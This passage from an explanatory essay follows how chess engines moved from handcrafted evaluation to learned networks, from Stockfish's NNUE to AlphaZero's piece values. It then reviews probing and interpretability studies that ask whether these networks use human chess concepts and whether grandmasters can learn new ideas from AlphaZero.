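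His first example was chess. He recalled that researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game were dismayed by Deep Blue's victory. They objected that "brute force" was not a general strategy and was not how people played. He wrote that the same thing happened in Go twenty years later, when search and self-play made decades of work on human Go knowledge irrelevant.

A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the human contribution had only moved, to designing the networks and the training data. His main example was the convolutional network, a type widely used for images. Its designers build in the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture, because learning this from examples would take far more training. He also complained that learning without built-in knowledge takes networks millions of examples, while people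 need only a handful.

Chess supports parts of both arguments. Deep Blue only partly fits Sutton's argument, because its builders gave it as much book knowledge as they could. AlphaZero fits it better, but people still chose its search method, the layout of its network and the way it encodes the board. Brooks is also right that this approach takes a lot of training. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps with 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions. But its built-in assumptions did not amount to chess knowledge, and nothing the designers supplied implied that an exposed king is bad. Silver and colleagues note that the network's layout suits Go, where a pattern means much the same anywhere on the board, better than chess, where pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the whole board.

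Sutton's lesson is close to Feynman's forecast, since both men expected engineers to do better by not copying people. But the lesson is about what engineers should build into a program, and it doesn't settle what a trained network will come to represent. Sutton wanted programs that "can discover like we can", so he hoped they would resemble people in some way.

### A small network for a fast search

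Stockfish's developers kept their fast search instead of copying AlphaZero's design, and replaced only the evaluation, using an idea from shogi. Nasu (2018), in *EUNN*, observed that most strong shogi programs used a fast but linear evaluation, in which each feature adds a fixed amount whatever else is on the board. He proposed a neural network small enough to run at about the same speed on an ordinary processor. The idea became known as NNUE, the initials of "efficiently updatable neural network" in reverse. The programmer Hisayori Noda brought it to Stockfish in 2019.

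cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* describes the first version in detail. The board appears twice in the input, once from the point of view of each king. Every input combines the square of that king with the kind and square of one other piece, such as "own king on g1, own knight on f3". There are 64 squares for the king, and 640 combinations of the ten kinds of other piece (five for each side) and their squares. One more place in the list is an unused leftover from shogi, so each view has 64 × 641 = 41,024 inputs. All but 30 or fewer are zero at any moment. No input describes king safety, pawn structure or mobility, and the network does not even receive the information whether a player may still castle.

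Each of these inputs has a column of 256 weights. The first layer adds up the columns of the inputs that equal 1, which gives 256 sums for each king's view. Suppose White's king is on g1 and White moves a knight from f3 to the empty square e5. In the White king's view, only two inputs change: "own knight on f3" goes from 1 to 0, and "own knight on e5" goes from 0 to 1. So the program updates the sums by subtracting the first input's column and adding the second's, instead of adding up all the columns again.

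With three sums instead of 256, the calculation might look like this:

| | Sum 1 | Sum 2 | Sum 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 12 | −5 | 30 |
| Subtract "knight on f3" | −4 | −1 | +2 |
| Add "knight on e5" | +7 | −3 | +5 |
| After the move | 15 | −9 | 37 |

The program does the same for the Black king's view, where the piece counts as an enemy knight. The two updates take 4 × 256 = 1,024 additions and subtractions. With 30 pieces besides the kings on the board, adding up every column again for both views would take 15,360. A capture changes a third input in each view. Only a king move takes much more arithmetic, because every input in that king's view includes the king's square. When the search takes a move back to try another, the program reverses these additions and subtractions.

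The remaining layers have about 17,500 weights in total, compared with about 10.5 million in the first. The program limits each sum to the range from 0 to 127, so the −9 above becomes 0. Because of these limits, the effect of one piece can depend on the others, which a plain sum of fixed amounts does not allow. The program then passes the 512 results through two layers of 32 units and combines the outputs into a single number, the evaluation for the player whose turn it is.

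The network still slowed the search. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reported that the version with the network searched more than 50 million positions a second, half as many as the classical version, so its better evaluation had to make up for the lost speed.

It did. In August 2020 the Stockfish team published a test of 60,000 fast games between the two versions. The network version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, and the team calculated a gain of 92.77 Elo points. We can check this with the formula for the expected score. The network version's points were 24,193 + ½ × 27,264 = 37,825, and 37,825/60,000 is 0.630. For a rating difference of 92.77,

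1/(1+10^(−92.77/400)) = 1/(1+0.586) = 0.630.

A second test gave each side eight processor threads and twice the time, and the gain was 89 points. The tests needed so many games because a small number gives little evidence of which program is stronger. Copeland describes a 600-game tournament in which the network version, the previous Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero (an open-source successor to AlphaZero) finished almost level.

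Stockfish's developers trained its 2020 network on millions of positions that the classical Stockfish had scored after a search, whereas AlphaZero had started from nothing. The network therefore inherited some judgements from the human rules it replaced. It could still become better than those rules, because it learned to give in one step an answer that the old program needed a search to find. If the rules rate a position as equal but a search finds that White wins a rook four moves later, the training score includes the rook.

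### What happened to the human rules

The rules stayed in the program for a while. *Stockfish NNUE*, a page from a wiki on chess programming, says that the developers soon returned to the classical evaluation for positions in which one side had much more material. The classical evaluation was good enough for these positions, and using it made the program up to 10 percent faster and added about 20 Elo points.

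Stockfish's developers deleted the handcrafted evaluation from the code in 2023, and Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, was the first version without it. That release also added a second, smaller network to evaluate easily decided positions, much the same job that the handcrafted rules had still been doing.

Human chess ideas returned as inputs to the network. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, gave its network new input features called "threat inputs". The developers' note, reproduced on a testing site in NCM's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), defines them as pairs in which one piece attacks the square of another. If White has a bishop on b5 and Black has a knight on c6, the input for that pair is 1. Attack was one of the relations that Chase and Simon recorded in 1973 when they studied how players group pieces.

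People supplied the concept of a threat, so its use here isn't evidence that the network discovered it. Threats can be computed from where the pieces stand, so the new inputs added no information that the network couldn't in principle derive. They help because a small network no longer has to use some of its units to compute threats. The gain was modest. In the developers' test of 63,424 fast games, the new version won 16,956 and lost 16,591, a gain of about 2 Elo points. In their slower tests the gain was about 4 and then about 7. All three figures are probably a little too high, because such tests stop once the new version has done well enough to pass.

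Stockfish 19, released later in 2026, removed the threat inputs that had turned out to be redundant, added inputs for pairs of pawns, and dropped the small second network. The developers kept whatever changes won games, without trying to make Stockfish either more or less human.

The source of the training scores has changed too. The developers trained Stockfish 18's network on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. For Stockfish 19, they used a Leela network to rescore all the training positions, which number in the hundreds of billions. Since Leela learns from self-play, the handcrafted rules have largely disappeared from the training data as well. People still choose the inputs and write much of the search.

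Learning did not make search unnecessary for the strongest play either. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 examines more than 500 million positions a second, more than twice as many as Deep Blue. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that one engine rating list had Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 in April 2026. *PAWN* (2026) gives the first version of Stockfish a rating of 2747 and Stockfish 18 a rating of 3692. With that 945-point difference, the first version would average less than half a point per 100 games against Stockfish 18.

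### What is a rook worth?

Piece values are the oldest handcrafted rule, and the first that most beginners learn. Tomašev and colleagues estimated the values implied by 10,000 games that AlphaZero played against itself at one second per move. They fitted a formula that predicts a game's result using only the difference between the two sides in the number of each kind of piece, then divided each piece's weight in the formula by the pawn's. They did the same for chess variants, after training a separate AlphaZero for each.

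| | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common textbook values | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| AlphaZero, normal chess | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| AlphaZero, pawns may always advance two squares | 1 | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| AlphaZero, pawns may also move sideways | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

For normal chess, AlphaZero's piece values are close to what people have taught for generations. The bishop is worth slightly more than the knight, as most strong players think. The rook is worth slightly more than in the human systems that Tomašev and colleagues mention, which range from 4.5 to 5.5. These differences can change a player's decision. Under the textbook values, a bishop and a knight are worth the same as a rook and a pawn. AlphaZero's values favour the rook and pawn by 6.63 to 6.38, although many players would rather have the bishop and knight.

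In the last two rows, pawns are more mobile and every other piece is worth less in comparison, so the values follow from the rules of the game. The program had no human games to copy them from. AlphaZero and human players arrived at similar values for normal chess because both had played a great deal of it.

However, these values summarise game results and were not read out of the network. AlphaZero evaluates the whole position, and its network may not contain a value for a rook at all. Tomašev and colleagues warn against treating the values as a standard. AlphaZero's games tend to be longer than human ones, which may raise the rook's value, since rooks gain strength as the board empties.

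### Playing without search

If a network learns to predict what a search would find, it may be able to play well without searching. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) tested this by training a transformer, the type of network that language models use, to imitate the evaluations of Stockfish 16. The largest version had 270 million weights and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess.

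That rating came from games against people. The network did not fully match Stockfish 16, and the researchers say that it would do badly in computer tournaments and that Leela's networks, which learned from self-play, are stronger when both play without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by developers aiming for strength, includes a position with a *fortress*, a defensive set-up that the side with more material cannot break down. A count of the pieces would give that side a large advantage, but the developers' network rates the position as a draw and picks the only move that holds it.

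*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, one of Leela's networks, also plays at grandmaster level from its policy output alone, and that it won all five games against a person rated above 2100. For each move, BT4 runs one calculation on the current position. By Feynman's measure, the number of positions a player examines, BT4 is further from Deep Blue than a master is, though there is evidence that such networks look ahead somewhat within that calculation.

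## Do chess networks use the same concepts as people?

AlphaZero's piece values came from the results of its games, so they don't tell us what its network represents. For that, researchers have to study its activations. The usual way to look for a human concept among them is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum that researchers train to calculate the concept from one layer's activations:

estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b.

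Here the *z*'s are activations, the *w*'s are the probe's weights and *b* is a constant. If three activations are 2, 0 and 3, the weights are 0.4, −1 and 0.1, and *b* is −0.2, the estimate is 0.9. Training changes only the probe, not the network. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a player is in check, the probe turns the sum into a probability.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, applied this method to a network that had never trained on a human game. They took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated the terms of Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation for each one, such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops or a pawn is pinned to the king. For most concepts, they trained a probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others.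 They repeated this for each of the network's 20 layers and at many stages of its training.

The score for a concept with a numerical value is

r² = 1 − Σ(true value − estimate)² / Σ(true value − average)².

Suppose three positions have true values of −1, 0 and 1, and the probe gives −0.8, 0.1 and 0.7. The squared errors add up to 0.14, and the squared differences between the true values and their average add up to 2, so r² is 1 − 0.14/2 = 0.93. A probe that always gave the average would score 0.

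A high probe score means little without controls. McGrath and colleagues trained the same probe on the raw input. If it does equally well there, the network has added nothing. They also replaced the concept with random numbers, because a probe could fit noise using the 16,384 activations in each layer, but the scores for random targets were zero everywhere. Finally, they probed the network before training, when its weights were still random.

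As a further safeguard, they penalised large weights so that each probe could use only a few activations. A more powerful probe might compute the concept itself instead of finding it in the network. But with this penalty, a low score can mean that the probe was too restricted, even when the information is present. In the longer first version of the study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that the difference in piece counts between the two sides became readable only after training, although a weighted sum of the raw input gives this difference exactly. That sum has to use nearly every square, which the penalty discourages.

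### What AlphaZero learned without human games

Many human chess concepts appeared in the network. From 64,000 training steps onwards, a probe could predict Stockfish's total score from the network's activations after ten layers, with an r² above 0.75. Probe accuracy for many concepts stayed low until about step 32,000 of a million, then rose quickly. In the trained network, accuracy typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. A second training run gave much the same pattern.

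McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's evaluation from human concepts. Material and space (control of squares in the centre) mattered first, while king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 training steps.

Kramnik, who also co-authored this study, reached a similar conclusion without probes. Before he saw the other results, he looked at games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the version from step 16,000 had a crude grasp of material, which human beginners also learn about first. The version from step 32,000 beat it in all 100 games. In his view, the next version, from step 64,000, understood king safety better, and by step 128,000 AlphaZero was good at judging which attacks would succeed.

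Some concepts were barely readable at any stage. A disproportionate number concerned pawns, perhaps because there are so many pawns on the board and the penalty discourages probes from using many activations. The scores for threats and material imbalance (bonuses for certain combinations of pieces, such as two bishops) peaked in an early layer of the trained network and then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use this information and then discard it, or may keep it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

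The second could happen if, for example, a layer has two activations, each 0 or 1, and a threat exists when exactly one of them is 1. The activations together determine whether there is a threat, but no weighted sum of them is high for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and low for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

In 12 of the positions with the most extreme errors, the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Because Stockfish's search plays out captures first, its evaluation function can ignore an imminent queen capture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. Both programs account for the loss of a queen, but in different parts of the calculation.

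### A different route through the openings

AlphaZero's opening play developed differently from human players'. McGrath and colleagues used *entropy* to measure how evenly its choice of White's first move was spread. Entropy is 4.32 bits (log₂ 20) when all 20 possible moves are equally likely, and 0 when one move is certain.

| | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
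| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps | 2.86 bits | about 7 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | about 1.3 |
| Top human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 bits | about 3.7 |

People at first overwhelmingly preferred to open by moving the king's pawn two squares and gradually accepted alternatives, whereas AlphaZero began with every opening move and discarded most of them. The comparison is a little unfair, because AlphaZero's record includes its games as a beginner, while the early human record consists of 135 games by relatively expert players. The noise added to AlphaZero's self-play also gives every move some chance of being played.

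AlphaZero's preferences also varied between training runs. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times and looked at Black's replies in the Ruy Lopez, the opening in which the Berlin Defence arises. Two of the networks gave the Berlin probabilities of 93 and 89 percent, while the other two gave it 5.5 and 8 percent and preferred an older move by Black's a-pawn. Many experts today consider the two moves equally good. So AlphaZero's preference for the Berlin, which seemed to match Kramnik's judgement, was partly due to chance in training. Since separately trained versions of AlphaZero can differ this much, a difference between AlphaZero and people isn't enough to show that machines understand the game in their own way.

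### King safety by another formula

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, studied Stockfish 14.1, which contained both a neural network and the old handcrafted evaluation. They ran both on the same 100,000 positions and tried to reproduce the network's evaluations with a weighted sum of the handcrafted terms. They report that the sum explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations.

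To see which terms mattered, they calculated how much r² rises when a term joins the formula, averaged over the possible combinations of the other terms. These were the largest contributions, along with threats:

| Term | Handcrafted evaluation | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Winnable (whether an endgame can be won) | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
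| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 |

Contributions of this kind should add up to the r² of the whole formula. They add up to 1 for the handcrafted evaluation and about 0.75 for the network. The network's total doesn't fit "less than half", so the exact share is uncertain. On either figure, a weighted sum of the old terms fails to account for at least a quarter of the network's evaluation. Material makes up almost the same share of what the terms explain in both (57 and 55 percent), although Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network puts less weight on it. The big change is in king safety, whose share falls from about 9 percent to under 3.

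The network does take the king into account, and Pálsson and Björnsson think it has found a better way to evaluate king safety. They examined positions in which the network and Stockfish's old handcrafted formula gave opposite sides a clear advantage. The formula often overestimated the danger from a queen or rook that could attack the king immediately, while the network judged such attacks more realistically. The network was also better at recognizing forks (attacks on two pieces at once), mating attacks and pawns about to promote, all without searching. A grandmaster would disagree with the formula in many positions too, so a network that departs from it may be closer to expert judgement or further away.

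### Do the deeper layers become alien?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim about the transformer that learned to imitate Stockfish 16. They conclude that its deeper layers, which make it strong, drift towards "alien representations". They tested six concepts, including knight outposts, open files and control of the centre, with three kinds of probe, where guessing would be right half the time. In the early layers, the best probes were right for up to 85 percent of positions, but by layer 15 of 18 accuracy was typically between 50 and 65 percent.

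Accuracy fell with all three kinds of probe, but this doesn't establish that conclusion. McGrath's group had already seen some concepts fade in later layers, and both of their explanations apply here. A network whose last layers must produce a decision doesn't need to keep every intermediate result. Similarly, a person who has decided to put a knight on an outpost no longer needs to keep the alternatives in mind, and we wouldn't call that decision alien.

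A drop in a linear probe's accuracy doesn't mean that the network has lost the information. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress the 768 numbers that describe a chess position into 32 and then reconstruct them. The network learned to do this almost perfectly, but during training a linear probe on the 32 numbers became worse at telling whether White had a queen. The 32 numbers must still have contained that information, because the network used them to put the queen back on the board. A small neural network used as a probe tracked the information much more accurately. Lomasov and colleagues also used a neural probe, but it was less accurate than their linear probes in nearly every test, so it can't rule out information stored in a more complicated form.

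The high accuracy in the early layers also needs checking, because part of this "human-like" stage could reflect the input. Lomasov and colleagues report no raw-input or random-target control. Two of their probes read only the activations attached to the move the network chose. One of the six concepts is the advance of the f-, g- and h-pawns, so if the chosen move is a g-pawn advance, a probe might identify the concept from the move alone, before the network has calculated much.

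*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) gives another reason not to assume that deeper layers hold stranger concepts. Litman studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network trained to predict the moves of human players at a chosen rating. He switched off each of its 128 attention heads (the units that carry information between squares) in turn and measured the effect on a move's score. He then calculated the average layer of the heads, weighted by the size of their effects. When he raised the rating setting from 700 to 2500, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks of king and queen. It also moved deeper for every other kind of move he tested, but by less. Knight forks are a standard human idea and Maia-3 is trained to predict human play, so stronger play can depend on deeper layers without becoming less human.

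### Shuffled starting positions

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the concepts in Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. Memorised openings are useless there, but concepts such as the outpost still apply. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on standard chess were less accurate on these positions. Lomasov and colleagues put the drop at 10 to 20 percent, but the drops in their results are smaller, from about 1 to 12 percentage points. The probe that did best on standard chess fell from 84 to 72 percent accuracy on knight outposts, and from 77 to 73 percent on control of the centre.

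They infer that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding. Some of the drop may come from the probes, though, because they were also trained on standard positions. Training them on Chess960 alone didn't generally help, but 40 examples per concept is very few for a probe with 1,024 weights. The network's play is better evidence. According to Lomasov and colleagues, its Elo rating falls from 2750 in standard chess to nearer amateur level in Chess960, which suggests that it depends heavily on familiar arrangements. But human players depend on them too, since Chase and Simon's master lost his advantage on random boards.

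### Reading a concept is not the same as using it

A probe shows that a concept can be read from a network, but not that the network uses it. The probe may even be detecting something other than the concept. A probe for danger to the king might respond to a nearby enemy queen, which usually accompanies danger, and it would still do well on new positions from the same kind of games. McGrath and colleagues call such a stand-in a confounder and say their probes can't distinguish it from the concept itself.

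It is hard to change one chess concept on its own and see what happens, because changing it can change others too. For example, if a queen is pinned to its king, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check, so two concepts change at once.

Pálsson and Björnsson measured the importance of concepts another way. They retrained Stockfish's network several times, each time leaving out all positions that contained a particular concept, and played 9,000 games between each restricted version and the normal one. The version trained without positions in which only one side had two bishops was 21.7 Elo points weaker. For two knights the loss was 10 points, although probes had detected the two concepts almost equally well. Leaving out an invented concept that should be irrelevant, having exactly five pawns on dark squares, lowered strength by 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error.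 Across the six concepts they tested, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the loss of strength was 0.69. Probe accuracy is therefore some guide to a concept's importance, but six concepts are too few to say how good a guide.

Later studies of chess networks distinguish between whether a concept can be decoded from a network and whether it affects the network's choice of move. *Playing Dumb* (2026) tests the second by changing the network's internal calculations. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) looks at the moves each layer would favour and calculates how they would change Stockfish 8's old evaluation terms.

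### Features that nobody named in advance

The most detailed work of this kind is *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, in which Lin and colleagues studied Leela's BT4 network playing without search. They didn't begin with a list of concepts. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained substitutes for parts of each layer. Each substitute has 16,384 possible *features*, but for each square it keeps only the 30 with the highest values and adds up their contributions to approximate the original part's output. Because so few features are active at once, each is more likely to represent one thing.

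Three chess players, two rated above 2000 and one above 1000, looked at the squares that activated each feature most strongly and scored their consistency from 1 to 5. Features from the substitutes for the ordinary units averaged 4.15, compared with 2.05 for the units themselves. Features from the substitutes for the attention heads averaged 3.73. The gap between the features and the ordinary units is large, though only three people did the scoring.

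Lin and colleagues also wrote rules for some of the features and tested them. *Precision* is the share of a feature's active squares that fit the rule, and *recall* is the share of rule-fitting squares on which the feature is active. BT4's layers are numbered from 0 to 14.

| Layer | What the feature marks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | A check that forces the loss of the player's rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
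| 6 | An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| 13 | A square where the player's queen or rook can give check | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| 14 | The destination of the predicted move | 99.2% | 78.7% |

The last two rows are further evidence that deep layers are not generally alien, although BT4 is a different network from the one Lomasov's group studied. When the feature in the second row is active, the human description is usually right, but the feature is inactive in almost nine in ten of the cases the description covers. So BT4 may divide what players regard as one tactic into several narrower ones.

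Because the features have known effects, researchers can change them and watch the chosen move change. In one position, White could checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8 percent, below the 35.8 percent it gave a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues found a feature for the squares that an enemy rook defends, which was active on g7 but not on h7. When they copied its activity to h7, as though the rook defended that pawn, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3 percent. BT4 was therefore using the fact that the rook did not defend h7, as a human player would.

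The network undervalued the mate because of a white pawn on g2, which protected the queen but had no part in the mate. When Lin and colleagues switched off the feature that detected this pawn, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6 percent. Removing the pawn from the board had nearly the same effect. The researchers' explanation is that the network rated White's position as more secure with the pawn there, and so put less weight on acting immediately.

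The evidence for the pawn's influence is good, but the evidence for that explanation is weaker. The researchers traced part of the effect to a feature concerned with exchanging queens, yet suppressing that feature raised the mating move's probability by less than 4 percentage points, a small part of the jump. The case is also unusual, since BT4 solved 99.6 percent of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles. Still, players know every concept identified in this mistake: a protected queen, a rook's line of defence and a bishop that supports the attack. A player would find it odd that an irrelevant pawn had so much influence on BT4's choice.

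### What "unlike human heuristics" can mean

The claim that a chess network uses features unlike human heuristics is best supported if it means that the network weights familiar concepts differently, combines them differently, or applies them where a person would not. Three examples fit this reading, and none requires a concept wholly foreign to people. Stockfish's network evaluates king safety without the formula that people wrote. AlphaZero's network accounts for a capture that Stockfish leaves to its search. BT4 detects that a queen is protected but gives that protection too much weight.

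However, these methods favour finding human concepts, because a probe can find only a concept somebody has already defined, and a rule can match only a feature somebody has described. When McGrath and colleagues divided AlphaZero's activations into 36 patterns per layer without using human labels, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. Lin and colleagues also found features they could not interpret, and the components they substituted for parts of the network did not fully reproduce what those parts do. So there is good evidence that the networks share many concepts with people, but no reliable estimate of how much of the networks' knowledge those concepts cover. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* therefore does not start from human labels when it searches for concepts absent from human play.

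## Do chess networks know things that people did not, and can people learn them?

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for chess concepts that people lack and tried to teach grandmasters what they found. They published a revised version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

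The researchers divide chess knowledge into what people and the machine both know, what only people know, and what only the machine knows. Both know about king safety. Probably only people know how to exploit a tired opponent, since AlphaZero trained against itself. The researchers define machine-only knowledge to include both concepts that people lack and new ways of reasoning with concepts they have, but not advantages that come purely from computing power. This definition is generous, because a new combination of familiar ideas is a smaller discovery than a new idea, and the examples they describe in detail are combinations.

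### Finding a concept that has no name

AlphaZero's tree search leaves a record of the line of play it settled on and the lines it rejected. Schut and colleagues assume that some concept explains the choice, and look for it in the activations. They take one layer's activations at each step along the chosen line and along a rejected one. Then they look for weights that make the weighted sum higher on the chosen line at every step, while keeping the total size of the weights as small as possible. With three activations, the data might look like this:

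| | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| After one move | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 4 |
| After two moves | 3, 0, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |

Weights of 1, 0 and 0 are enough here, because they give 2 against 1 and then 3 against 1. The first activation alone separates the two lines, so it is the candidate concept. In a real layer, which has thousands of activations, the preference for small weights sets most weights to zero. When AlphaZero seemed to have chosen a line to avoid something, the researchers reversed the comparison. They applied the method to positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, hoping to find ideas the network had learned late.

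The method produces many candidate concepts, including familiar ideas and patterns that fit only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers collected other positions in which the same weights separated the chosen line from a rejected one. As the student, they picked the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's preferred move in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on a concept's positions improved much faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples could bring a student to a level that had taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach through self-play.

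This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The researchers attribute the figure to the requirement that the student start out without the concept, so a concept that even early versions of AlphaZero had learned could fail. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 97.6 percent of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable.

The last filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's weights from the main directions in which activations vary across AlphaZero's games, and from the same number of directions taken from human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates survived both filters.

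### Do AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack?

The evidence that there was anything new to find is a comparison of *ranks*. The rank of a set of activations is the number of independent directions in which they vary. If one activation is always twice another, the two contribute only one direction. The researchers ran 17,184 positions through AlphaZero's network. At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games, so at least 412 directions occur in the first set and not in the second. The ranks of the raw input were nearly equal (728 and 730), which makes it less likely that AlphaZero's games simply contain more varied positions.

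This is weak evidence about knowledge, though. A direction adds one to the rank however little the activations vary along it, and it need not correspond to any concept. All the activations come from AlphaZero's network, even when the positions come from human games. The comparison suggests that AlphaZero reaches situations that grandmasters don't, but a grandmaster might understand such a situation on meeting it. The novelty filter has the same weakness, because it tests only for what appears in human games, and human players know more than that.

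### The trial with four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues therefore tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each received a different set of three or four concepts. The test had three phases, each with four puzzles per concept. The grandmasters first looked for the best move without help, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept.

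| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

(The 2025 version gives the last score as 7 of 15, but lists a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits 16.)

All four improved, but together they solved only eleven more puzzles in the last phase than in the first. Because the researchers assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, we can estimate the probability of such gains arising by luck. Suppose grandmaster 1 learned nothing and would have solved the same 5 of the 24 puzzles in either phase. The chance that all five were assigned to the last phase is 792/42,504, or about 2 percent. The same calculation gives about 21 percent for a gain at least as large as grandmaster 2's, 33 percent for grandmaster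 3's and 50 percent for grandmaster 4's. For a combined gain at least as large as theirs, the chance is roughly 2 percent, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation.

The researchers' own statistics look stronger than this, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept and a standard error of 0.12, which puts the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But they report that scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. Even if the gains varied as little as those counts allow, the standard error would be about 0.32, and the average gain would be less than three standard errors above zero.

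A bigger problem is the lack of a control group for the grandmasters. When the researchers taught networks, they compared each student network with one trained on random positions. The grandmasters might have improved just as much after studying any set of AlphaZero's surprising moves. The researchers acknowledge that the second phase may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive ideas in general, though they think players this strong do so anyway.

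An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice. A grandmaster who found a different move of equal strength got no credit, and one who got better at predicting AlphaZero's choices could score higher without playing any better. Some of those choices may be accidents of training, since separately trained versions of AlphaZero differed on the Berlin Defence. The ideas were also not entirely new to the players, who together solved 13 of the 52 puzzles before any instruction.

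### A bishop that takes a detour

The best-documented concept shows what the grandmasters were supposed to learn. In one puzzle, the grandmaster put White's bishop on e3 at move nine, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead. Black can drive the bishop away by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. The resulting position differs from the grandmaster's only in that Black's pawn is on h6.

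That pawn decides the game a few moves later. In AlphaZero's main line, Black castles behind it, and White then gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual values, White loses 9 points and gains 6, and the trade is also unfavorable by AlphaZero's own average values. But White is better because the pawn's advance has weakened the shelter around Black's king, and White would be lost if the pawn were still on h7.

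A second puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move to d2. It prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king, to gain space and open the position. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" but the pawn advance "not natural". After the teaching phase, the grandmaster's score for the concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but using these ideas together in positions where a person would not look for them was new. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common, and their method doesn't describe the concept in words. We should therefore hesitate to say that the grandmaster acquired AlphaZero's concept, since a player could solve two more puzzles after learning something narrower or broader.

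Schut and colleagues describe a concept that a grandmaster did not learn. The player found AlphaZero's pawn advance 33.g4 in one puzzle but missed 18.a4 in another. Analysts had already noticed that AlphaZero often advances pawns at the side of the board with moves like a4. A player can know that pattern and still not see when to use it. But with only four puzzles in a phase, one unusually hard puzzle can also make a concept look unlearned.

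### Move 37 and the Go professionals

The most famous candidate for knowledge that only a machine had is a move in Go. On 10 March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played its second game in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and its 37th move astonished Lee and the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Plenty of blunders are unlikely too, but move 37 is interesting because it was also very strong.

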